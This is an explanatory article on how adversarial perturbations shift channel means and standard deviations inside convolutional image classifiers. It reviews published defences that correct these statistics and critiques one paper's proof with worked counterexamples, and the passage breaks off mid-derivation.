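# How adversarial perturbations shift channel means and standard deviations in convolutional networks, and whether correcting them restores robustness

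## Feature maps, channel statistics and adversarial attacks

A convolutional neural network is an image classifier built from a stack of layers, each of which responds to local patterns in the output of the layer below. Very small changes to an image, often invisible to a person, can make such a network misclassify it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which named these altered images "adversarial examples", found that the changes have to be computed deliberately rather than made at random. They also shift values inside the network, including the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and several defences are designed to reverse these shifts. Whether that makes a network robust depends on which means and standard deviations the defence corrects and on the strength of the attack.

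### Convolutions, channels and batches

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, often 3 by 3, across all three grids at once. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid, called a feature map. A layer has many such windows (filters), each with its own weights. Each filter fills one channel of the layer's output, and that channel holds a different feature map for each image.

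Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a general formula for the operation. For an ordinary image grid it amounts to

$$y_k(u) = n^{-1/2}\sum_{i}\sum_{c} w_{i,k,c}\; x_c(u + o_i).$$

Here $x_c(u)$ is the value of input channel $c$ at position $u$, and $y_k(u)$ is the value of output channel $k$ at the same position. The $n$ offsets $o_i$ give the positions under the window ($n = 9$ for a 3 by 3 window), and $w_{i,k,c}$ is the weight that joins input channel $c$ to output channel $k$ at the $i$-th offset. The factor in front only keeps the magnitude of the output steady. The weights do not depend on $u$, so every entry of a feature map measures the same pattern at a different position, which is why averaging a map over its positions makes sense.

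The sum then passes through an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a small network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It has two convolutional layers of 64 channels, then two of 128, and it shrinks the maps after each pair. Fully connected layers then produce one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

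Networks process images in groups, called batches, because the hardware handles many images at once more efficiently than one at a time. The grouping does not affect the result for most layers, with the exception of batch normalisation, described below.

### Three different kinds of channel statistic

Let $z_{b,c}^{i,j}$ be the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of image $b$'s feature map in channel $c$, where each map has $H$ rows and $W$ columns and the batch holds $B$ images. The channel mean and channel spread of one image, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, define them, are

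$$\mu_{b,c} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} z_{b,c}^{i,j}, \qquad \sigma_{b,c} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left(z_{b,c}^{i,j}-\mu_{b,c}\right)^2}.$$

A channel's mean is high when the filter's pattern is strong across the image, and its standard deviation is high when the pattern is strong in some places and weak in others.

Take a batch of two images and a single channel with 2 by 2 maps:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}7 & 13\\ 7 & 13\end{pmatrix}.$$

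Image P has a channel mean of 2, and every value differs from that mean by 1, so its channel spread is 1. Image Q has a channel mean of 10 and a channel spread of 3.

The spread across images is a different quantity. It measures how far the channel means differ from one image to the next, and there is a matching figure for the channel spreads:

$$s_{\mu,c} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\left(\mu_{b,c}-\bar\mu_c\right)^2}, \qquad s_{\sigma,c} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\left(\sigma_{b,c}-\bar\sigma_c\right)^2},$$

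where the bars denote averages over the batch. In the example the channel means are 2 and 10, which average 6 and lie 4 either side of it, so $s_\mu = 4$. The channel spreads are 1 and 3, so $s_\sigma = 1$.

Batch statistics are the mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$ of all the values in the channel, pooled over every position of every image. Here there are eight values, with mean 6. Their squared distances from 6 are 25, 9, 9 and 25 for P and 1, 49, 1 and 49 for Q. These add up to 168, so the pooled variance is 168/8 = 21.

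| | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Image Q | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| The two channel means, across images | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| The two channel spreads, across images | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All eight values pooled | 6 | 4.58 | 21 |

An identity ties these together. The pooled variance equals the average variance within images plus the variance of the image means:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_{b,c}^2 \;+\; s_{\mu,c}^2.$$

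This holds because each value's distance from the pooled mean is its distance from its own image's mean plus that image mean's distance from the pooled mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the distances from an image's own mean sum to zero. In the example, the within-image variances 1 and 9 average 5, the variance of the means is 16, and 5 + 16 = 21. The average within-image variance splits in the same way, into the squared average channel standard deviation plus $s_\sigma^2$ (4 + 1 = 5).

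The pooled variance alone therefore cannot show whether images have become more alike. Two images that both had channel mean 6 and within-image variance 21 would also give a pooled variance of 21, even though their means are identical. In the literature, "the variance of the features" can mean any of these quantities. Two studies report different shifts under attack, and neither finding implies the other. Wang and colleagues report a shift in the distribution of single-image statistics, while Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, report a shift in the pooled batch statistics.

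### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that standardises each channel. Their aim was to speed up training, not to improve robustness to attack. On ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, one version of their network matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, though it also used a higher learning rate and other training changes.

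During training the layer replaces each value $z$ in channel $c$ by

$$\gamma_c\,\frac{z - m_c}{\sqrt{v_c + \eta}} + \beta_c,$$

where $m_c$ and $v_c$ are the batch statistics, $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ along with its other weights. Leave out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\eta$, and the example batch has 6 subtracted and is divided by 4.58. P's values of 1 and 3 become −1.09 and −0.65. Q's 7 and 13 become 0.22 and 1.53. The pooled mean is now 0 and the pooled variance 1, but P's own channel mean is −0.87 and Q's is 0.87. Batch normalisation sets the pooled statistics and leaves the images as different from each other as before, up to a common scale.

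It also makes the result for one image depend on the other images in the batch. If a second copy of P replaces Q, the batch has mean 2 and variance 1, so P's 1 and 3 become −1 and 1.

At test time this dependence is unwelcome, since a prediction ought not to change with whichever other images happen to arrive alongside. Ioffe and Szegedy accordingly switch to fixed statistics that represent the training data as a whole. In the usual implementation, which Awais and colleagues write out, the network keeps a running average during training,

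$$\hat m_c \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat m_c + \tau\, m_c,$$

with a similar update for the variance and a small $\tau$ that controls how fast old batches fade. These are the stored statistics. Suppose they were a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. P's values would then become −1 and −0.5 whatever else was in the batch. The layer has turned into a fixed straight-line function for each channel, so if something raises an image's channel mean, the rise goes straight through to the next layer, multiplied by a constant.

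### Adversarial perturbations and their limit

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ such that the network classifies $x$ correctly and $x + \delta$ wrongly, while $\delta$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the size of $\delta$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so on a scale of 0 to 255 no value may change by more than 8. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, which permits a larger change in a few pixels if the rest barely change. These norms are conventions, and Carlini and Wagner remark that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

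Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why so small a change matters. The model's output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at a limit of 8/255 the output moves by about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the output by less than $2m$ if the weights are of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way.

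Daniely and Mehalel prove that in a convolutional network with random weights and two classes, a single gradient step on the input flips the prediction with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step's $L_2$ length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, and this is essentially as short as possible. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, channel counts that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. It covers only untrained networks, but it suggests that adversarial vulnerability does not come solely from flaws in the training data.

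### Four attacks

The first three attacks below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network and can compute gradients through it. The gradient of the loss (the number that training reduces) gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss most.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one full-size step in that direction: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. It requires only one gradient computation. Carlini and Wagner point out that it was designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation.

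**PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the limit after any step that takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a random point within the limit. Their hardest test on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8.

**The CW attack**, from Carlini and Wagner, minimises $\|\delta\| + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is positive until the network gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. A search over the constant $c$ finds a value at which the attack just succeeds, and the resulting perturbation is close to the smallest that changes the prediction.

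*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces **AutoAttack**, an ensemble of four attacks that need no manual tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that set step sizes automatically; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification; and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

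PGD and CW can end at different distances from the decision boundary, which will matter a good deal. PGD increases the loss as far as it can within a fixed limit on the perturbation. Its objective doesn't reward a smaller perturbation, so it continues after the prediction has flipped and can end well inside the wrong class. In its default setting, CW's objective doesn't reward going further once the prediction has flipped, so CW then shrinks the perturbation and ends just over the boundary. Croce and Hein note, in connection with FAB, that a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo such adversarial examples, so they left FAB out when testing defences that contain randomness.

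The label "CW" also refers to more than one attack. Mądry and colleagues use it for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function and the usual limit on perturbation size. The original attack has no preset limit and succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried on their undefended networks, so the natural measure of it is the size of the perturbation it needed. An accuracy "under CW" means little unless the experimenters also give the limit or the number of search steps.

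### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit on perturbation size. It is an upper bound on the network's real robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy varied with the attack, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Croce and Hein later measured 44.0% under AutoAttack for a model from the same group.

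The attacker's access to the network also matters. When Mądry and colleagues computed the 7-step PGD perturbations on an independently trained copy of the network and applied them to the original, accuracy was 64.2% instead of 50.0%. With perturbations computed on a version without adversarial training, it was 86.0%. Perturbations computed on a slightly different network can make the tested network look far more robust than it is.

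Such overestimates were common in published work. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack has since become a standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

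The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds a damaging perturbation for each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM images of handwritten digits, which cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation limits, a network trained on FGSM images overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD images.

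Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reaches 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, compared with the 87.3% above. Adversarial training also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and sometimes dozens of times as much, according to Wang and colleagues. Correcting channel statistics takes almost no computation by comparison, which is much of its appeal.

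## How a perturbed image changes its channel means and spreads

A perturbation of at most 8/255 per colour value barely changes the average brightness of an image. The larger changes in channel means and standard deviations arise inside the network, because convolutions alternate with activation functions. Most of this mechanism can be seen in a single layer.

### One convolution

Take the convolution formula given earlier, absorb its constant factor into the weights, and add a bias $b_k$, a constant that the layer may learn for each output channel. Suppose that the window moves one position at a time (stride 1) and wraps around at the edges, so that a window hanging over the right-hand side of the map takes its missing values from the left. Each weight then meets every value of the input map exactly once, and averaging the output over all positions gives

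$$\mu_k = b_k + \sum_c S_{k,c}\,\mu_c, \qquad S_{k,c} = \sum_i w_{i,k,c}.$$

The mean of an output channel is the bias plus a sum over the input channels, in which each input channel's mean is multiplied by the total of the kernel weights connecting it to the output channel. The output mean therefore doesn't depend on how the values are arranged within each input channel.

The first convolutional layer is linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the mean of output channel $k$ by $\sum_c S_{k,c}\,\bar\delta_c$, where $S_{k,c}$ is the sum of filter $k$'s weights for input channel $c$ and $\bar\delta_c$ is the perturbation's average in that channel. If the perturbation averages zero in each colour channel, it changes none of the layer's output means, whatever the filters are. Even a perturbation that brightens every pixel has little effect on the mean output of a filter whose weights sum to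 nearly zero, such as an edge detector.

A perturbation can change a channel's spread much more than its mean. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter on one input channel has weights that alternate between 1 and −1 like a chessboard, with 1 in the centre and at the corners. The weights sum to 1, and their absolute values sum to 9. Adding $\epsilon$ to every input value raises the output mean by $\epsilon$. If the map has even sides, adding and subtracting $\epsilon$ in a matching chessboard pattern raises half the output values by $9\epsilon$ and lowers the other half by $9\epsilon$, so the mean stays the same. On a flat grey image, the channel spread goes from 0 to $9\epsilon$.

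On an image with a pattern of its own, the spread can go either way. If a zero-mean change $\Delta$ reaches a feature map $z$, the new variance is

$$\mathrm{var}(z) + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(z,\Delta) + \mathrm{var}(\Delta).$$

Image P from the earlier example has the values 1, 3, 3 and 1, with mean 2 and spread 1. Adding 0.5 to the 3s and subtracting it from the 1s raises the spread to 1.5. The opposite change lowers it to 0.5, and the mean stays at 2 either way. Random noise has a covariance close to zero with the image, so it tends to raise the spread slightly. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so their covariance can be large, and either positive or negative.

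Real networks depart a little from these assumptions. Most pad their inputs with zeros, so values near the border count in fewer windows and a zero-mean perturbation can shift the output mean slightly. A stride of 2 can cause a larger shift. For example, a 1 by 1 filter with stride 2 uses only one position in four, so a perturbation of $+\epsilon$ at those positions and $-\epsilon/3$ at the rest has zero mean but still moves the output mean by $\epsilon$ times the weight. ResNets, which most of the experiments below use, usually have a few such layers in the shortcuts that carry a block's input past its convolutions.

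### From spread to mean

The ReLU turns a change in spread into a change in mean. Subtracting 2 from image P's values gives −1, 1, 1 and −1, which have mean 0. After the ReLU they are 0, 1, 1 and 0, with mean 0.5. The versions with spread 1.5 and 0.5 also have mean 0 before the ReLU, but afterward their means are 0.75 and 0.25, respectively.

For a large map whose values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean after the ReLU is

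$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399\,\sigma.$$

If a perturbation raises the spread before the ReLU by 20%, from 1 to 1.2, the mean and spread after the ReLU also rise by 20%. The mean rises from 0.399 to 0.479 and the spread from 0.584 to 0.701.

A channel with a nonzero mean $m$ is less sensitive to changes in $\sigma$ than one centred on zero. A small increase in $\sigma$ raises its mean output after the ReLU by $\varphi(m/\sigma)$ times that increase, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. This factor is 0.399 at $m = 0$ but only 0.054 when $m$ is two standard deviations from zero, because the ReLU then leaves nearly all the values unchanged or sets nearly all of them to zero. Batch normalisation tends to put channels in the sensitive range, since it centres each one near zero before adding the learned offset. At test time it only scales and shifts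 each channel by fixed amounts, so it doesn't otherwise affect the argument.

### From layer to layer

The next convolution combines the shifts in its input channels' means in the proportions $S_{k,c}$. Suppose 64 input channels have each moved by 0.08, as in the Gaussian example, and each $S_{k,c}$ is 0.1 or −0.1. The output mean moves by 0.51 if the signs all match, and typically by about 0.06 if they are random. This applies Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about pixels to channels. From the second layer on, a shift in the mean passes through the ReLU along with any further change in spread, so both statistics can keep drifting through the network. The algebra does not imply that they drift upwards or that the drift grows at every layer.

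At the end of a ResNet the link to the prediction becomes exact. The network averages each of its final feature maps over all positions and passes only these averages to a linear classifier. The score for class $y$ is therefore

$$s_y = a_y + \sum_c v_{y,c}\,\mu_c,$$

where $v_{y,c}$ is the weight of channel $c$ for class $y$ and $a_y$ is a constant. The final channel spreads have no effect on the prediction. To change the prediction from $y$ to $t$, an attack has to move the final channel means by amounts $\Delta\mu_c$ such that

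$$\sum_c (v_{t,c} - v_{y,c})\,\Delta\mu_c > s_y - s_t.$$

So every successful attack on such a network shifts channel means in the last layer. Experiments are needed to find out which channels' means shift, in which direction, and whether the means of different images move closer together.

### Changes across images and across batches

Wang and colleagues compared clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet that applies normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution. The network was trained with MLCAT, a variant of adversarial training. The attacks were PGD, with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255, and the $L_2$ form of CW. Under both attacks, the channel means and spreads varied less from image to image than they did for clean images, so $s_\mu$ and $s_\sigma$ both fell. They infer that attacked images are harder for the network to tell apart, and they offer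 a proof that attacks will usually have this effect, which the next section examines.

The paper's evidence consists of smoothed density curves for statistics averaged over 512 channels. Such an average can stay the same while individual channels shift far in opposite directions. The paper's fine-tuning procedure has separate rules for channels whose mean rises under attack and channels whose mean falls.

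The paper also includes a few feature maps from LeNet-5, a small network trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits. After an FGSM attack, the strongest points in these maps stand out less from the background. That would lower the channel spread, as in the version of image P with spread 0.5, but there are too few maps to tell how common this is.

Awais and colleagues added PGD perturbations to all the CIFAR-10 validation images, ran the perturbed images through a ResNet-20, and calculated how far each channel's batch mean and variance were from the stored statistics. The batch statistics did not match the stored ones, and a channel that was off in one batch tended to be off in a similar way in the others. Random variation in which images fell into each batch therefore can't fully explain the mismatch.

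The plotted differences are for attacked batches only, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch the attack caused. Clean test batches could have a steady offset too, for example because training images are usually randomly cropped and test images aren't. Awais and colleagues note that the size of the differences changed with the attack, which suggests that the attack accounts for at least part of them. Accuracy under attack also rises when batch statistics replace the stored ones, though this is less direct evidence. A later journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), locates the shift in the output of the batch normalisation layer, whereas the 2020 paper located it in the input. With stored statistics, the two shifts differ only by a constant factor in each channel.

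If images became more alike and their maps became flatter, the pooled variance would fall below its clean value. Awais and colleagues report that the variance differed from the stored value but give no common direction for the difference, so their result doesn't show whether the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found also happened in the ResNet-20.

### Larger and more uniform activations

A third set of measurements seems at first to contradict the earlier ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacked images produce larger and "more uniform" activations than clean images do. These activations are channel means in the layer just before the linear classifier. The measurements used CIFAR-10 images attacked with 20-step PGD, in a ResNet-18 and in VGG16, an older design without shortcuts.

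After ordinary training, channel means were generally higher for attacked images than for clean ones in both networks. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering the means for attacked images. According to Bai and colleagues, it does this by limiting how sharply the later layers respond to changes in their input. They also attribute the higher means to distortions that accumulate from layer to layer. The derivation above makes that plausible, but they plot magnitudes only for the penultimate layer, so the plots don't show the accumulation.

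Bai and colleagues based their claim about uniformity on how often each channel was active across the test images of one class. They counted a channel as active if its mean exceeded 1% of the largest mean among the 512 channels. Clean images activated some channels nearly always and others rarely, while attacked images activated the rare ones more often and the common ones less often. Adversarial training brought the two profiles closer, but attacked images still activated many of the rare channels too often, roughly the 350th to the 500th in order of frequency. The pattern also appeared on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and in a much deeper ResNet-152 on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

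The threshold in this count is a fraction of the strongest channel's value, so if an attack lowers that value, weak channels can begin to count as active without having changed. Bai and colleagues got the same general pattern with thresholds of 0.5% and 5%, but those are fractions of the same maximum, so they have the same problem.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) partly confirm this in *CIFS*. They sorted the 512 final channels of a ResNet-18 by their weights for the true class, the $v_{y,c}$ above. In a normally trained network, clean images mostly activated channels that raise the true class's score, while images attacked with 20-step PGD amplified channels that lower it. Adversarial training made the channel activations of clean and attacked images largely similar, but around 150 channels at the low end of the ordering remained more active under attack. Much of this follows from the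 formula for the score, because raising a channel with a negative weight is one of the two ways to lower the true class's score.

Yan and colleagues divided the channel means by their largest value before plotting them, so their plot supports a redistribution among channels but gives little evidence about an overall rise. This scaling can also exaggerate changes. If two channels have means of 4 and 1 on clean images and 2 and 1 on attacked images, dividing each pair by its larger value makes the second channel's mean appear to double, from 0.25 to 0.5, although it hasn't changed.

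### Whether the measurements conflict

The uniformity that Bai and colleagues describe is across channels, whereas the narrowing in Wang and colleagues' curves is across images. An attack can produce both, as the invented channel means below illustrate.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, clean | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Image B, clean | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Image A, attacked | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
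| Image B, attacked | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Here the attack raises the average channel mean from 2 to 2.5 and makes the two channels more equal within each image. It also reduces the spread across images in each channel from 2 to 0.5. The last column shows the rise but not the narrower spread, because the two images have the same average as each other before the attack, and again after it. Averaging over channels can hide such changes, so curves averaged over 512 channels can't show whether activation has become more uniform across channels.

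Bai and colleagues found an overall rise in channel means, which Wang and colleagues do not mention. Training method is probably the main reason for this difference. Wang and colleagues' network was adversarially trained, and when Bai and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training with the same layer and attack, the gap in magnitude narrowed after adversarial training. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation for these two studies, because a standard ResNet-18 has 512 channels only in its last group of blocks, so both teams probably measured near the end of the network.

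The choice of layer matters more when comparing with Awais and colleagues, who measured the inputs to batch normalisation throughout the network. In a ResNet-20, these inputs are convolution outputs that have not yet passed through a ReLU, so a change in their spread may not yet have become a change in their mean.

The narrowing across images has the weakest support of these findings because the curves come from one adversarially trained network on one dataset. They do not show whether images also become more alike in a network with ordinary training, where attacks do the most damage.

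### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing under stronger attacks

Bai and colleagues turned their observation into a defence called Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), which they combine with adversarial training. A module late in the network averages each feature map and feeds the resulting channel means to its own small linear classifier. The module then multiplies each feature map by that classifier's weight for the true class during training, or for the class the classifier predicts at test time. This rescales a channel's mean and spread by the same factor, so it is a form of recalibration, though it uses no information from the rest of the batch.

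The module brought the activation frequencies of clean and attacked images much closer together. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.9% under 20-step PGD, and from 49.0% to 53.3% under PGD with the CW loss. Adding the module to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, raised accuracy under the CW loss much more, from 50.9% to 67.2%. Under AutoAttack, however, the same two models scored 47.5% and 48.4%, a gain of about 1 percentage point rather than 16.

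At test time the module's multipliers depend on its own prediction, so an attacker who fools the small classifier makes the module strengthen the channels of the wrong class. Bai and colleagues allowed for this by attacking the module's loss and the network's loss together, in the proportions used in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the proportions. When 20-step PGD attacked only the final prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, higher than the 86.7% on clean images, so the attack had evidently failed to find a useful direction. When it attacked one of the two inserted modules instead, accuracy fell to 45.3%, below the 46.6% of the same network without CAS.

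The two groups report opposite results under the stronger attacks. All figures below are accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Best" means the most robust point during training, and "last" means the end of training.

| Test | Adversarial training alone | With CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack, best | 46.6% | 47.4% |
| Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack, last | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| Yan and colleagues, PGD with 100 steps, best | 49.5% | 45.7% |
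| Yan and colleagues, PGD with 100 steps, last | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| Yan and colleagues, reduced AutoAttack, last | 44.0% | 42.7% |

Yan and colleagues trained their own copies and were promoting a competing defence. Their reduced AutoAttack used two kinds of attack on only 2,000 images, so a difference of 1.3 points could be chance. The 100-step PGD results are harder to dismiss, especially the drop of almost four points at the best stage of training. But even on Bai and colleagues' own figures, CAS adds less than three points under AutoAttack, and less than one if training stops at the best stage. Making the activation profiles of attacked images resemble those of clean images evidently improves accuracy little by itself.

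The competing defence, CIFS, also multiplies channels by estimates of their importance, but it bases those estimates on the two most likely classes. The true class of an attacked image is often still the second most likely, so a wrong top prediction need not suppress the channels that matter. At the end of training, CIFS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.7% to 48.7%. At the best point in training, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 49.5% and 49.8%, and in a wider network plain adversarial training did better than CIFS, with 54.2% against 52.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from less overfitting late in training.

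### The size of the shift and robustness

*Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, tracks the shift as a network learns to resist attacks. They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks on attacked images for 20 passes through the training data. At each stage they measured the $L_\infty$ distance between the features of clean and attacked images in the last hidden layer. In a ResNet-18 those features are the 512 final channel means, so the distance is the largest change in any one of them.

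Under three existing fine-tuning methods, the distance between the features of an image's clean and perturbed versions tended to grow during fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues consider this an anomaly, since a robust network should extract similar features from both versions, and say it also happens in full adversarial training. But they also note that fine-tuned models always performed best after the last pass, when the distance was at or near its largest. This growth need not contradict Bai and colleagues, who compared finished networks with and without adversarial training. A raw distance also grows if all the features become larger.

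As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the features into two parts with two linear maps. They train the first part to predict a wrong class, push the second part away from the first, and align the second with the original network's clean features. After training, they keep only the second part and merge its linear map into the final classifier, so the finished model has no extra module for an attacker to exploit. The feature distance was 0.212 with this method, 0.236 with plain fine-tuning, and 0.453 with ARREST, an existing method.

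A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with the new method, 46.2% with ARREST and 45.5% with plain fine-tuning. The new method had the smallest gap and was the most robust, but ARREST had nearly twice the gap of plain fine-tuning and was still slightly more robust. The formula for the class scores suggests why the size of the gap is a poor guide to robustness. A change in the channel means lowers the true class's lead over another class only to the extent that it follows the differences between the classifier's weights for those two classes, so a network can tolerate a large shift in any other direction.

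## Does an attack have to make images' statistics more alike?

In the one network that Wang and colleagues measured, channel means and standard deviations varied less from image to image after an attack. They also offer a proof that this should happen in general, and their abstract calls the shift in feature statistics a "universal phenomenon". If they were right, a defence could rely on this reduced variation in any network. The proof has gaps, but two of its three claims follow from a stronger assumption.

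### The propositions and their proof

Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ be the mean and variance of the values of image $i$ in a set of $N$ clean images. A prime marks the same quantity after an attack. Wang and colleagues claim that "with a high probability"

$$\mathrm{var}(\mu') \le \mathrm{var}(\mu), \qquad \mathrm{E}(\sigma'^2) \le \mathrm{E}(\sigma^2), \qquad \mathrm{var}(\sigma'^2) \le \mathrm{var}(\sigma^2),$$

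where the averages and variances run over the images. In words, the images' means move closer together, the average variance within an image falls, and the images' variances also move closer together.

The proof uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. Wang and colleagues assume that if a network has some robustness, every attacked image lies in the hull of the clean images. They reason that an attack usually pushes an image towards the boundary with another class, and a small step in that direction should stay inside the hull.

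Write each image as a row of $d$ numbers and stack the rows into a matrix $X$. The assumption then becomes

$$X' = WX, \qquad 0 \le w_{ij} < 1, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

The mean of a blend is the same blend of the means, so $\mu' = W\mu$. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attack leaves the average of the means unchanged, which gives

$$\mathrm{var}(\mu) - \mathrm{var}(\mu') = \frac{1}{N}\,\mu^\top (I - W^\top W)\,\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (1-\lambda_k)\,z_k^2.$$

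Here $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ (the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions), and $z_k$ is the component of $\mu$ along the $k$-th direction. The variance cannot rise if no eigenvalue exceeds 1. But Wang and colleagues show only that the eigenvalues add up to at most $N$, so some can exceed 1.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose four images have means −1, 0, 0 and 1, and an attack blends them with the weights

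$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 & 0 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0 & 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The means become −0.99, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.99. Their average is still 0, so both assumptions hold, but their variance rises from 0.500 to 0.510. The eigenvalues are 1.085 and 0.575, each occurring twice, so two of them are above 1 even though their sum, 3.32, is below 4.

The outer images barely move, while each inner image moves a fifth of the way towards an outer one. The hull assumption stops images from going beyond the most extreme clean ones, but the inner images can still spread out. Four is the smallest number of images for which the variance of the means can rise under these assumptions.

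The average variance within images can rise too. Image P from the earlier examples has values 1, 3, 3 and 1, and a flat image has values that are all 2. If the flat image moves a fifth of the way towards P, and P moves a hundredth of the way towards the flat image, their variances go from 0 and 1 to 0.04 and 0.98, so the average rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Both means stay at 2, so the variance of the means stays at 0, which the claim about means allows. Wang and colleagues derive the fall in average variance from that claim, but the derivation doesn't work, because here the claim holds and the average variance rises.

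### The missing condition

Both claims hold if the columns of $W$ also sum to one. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. Applying it to each attacked image and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_i \mu_i'^2 \;\le\; \sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mu_j^2 \;=\; \sum_j c_j\,\mu_j^2, \qquad c_j = \sum_i w_{ij}.$$

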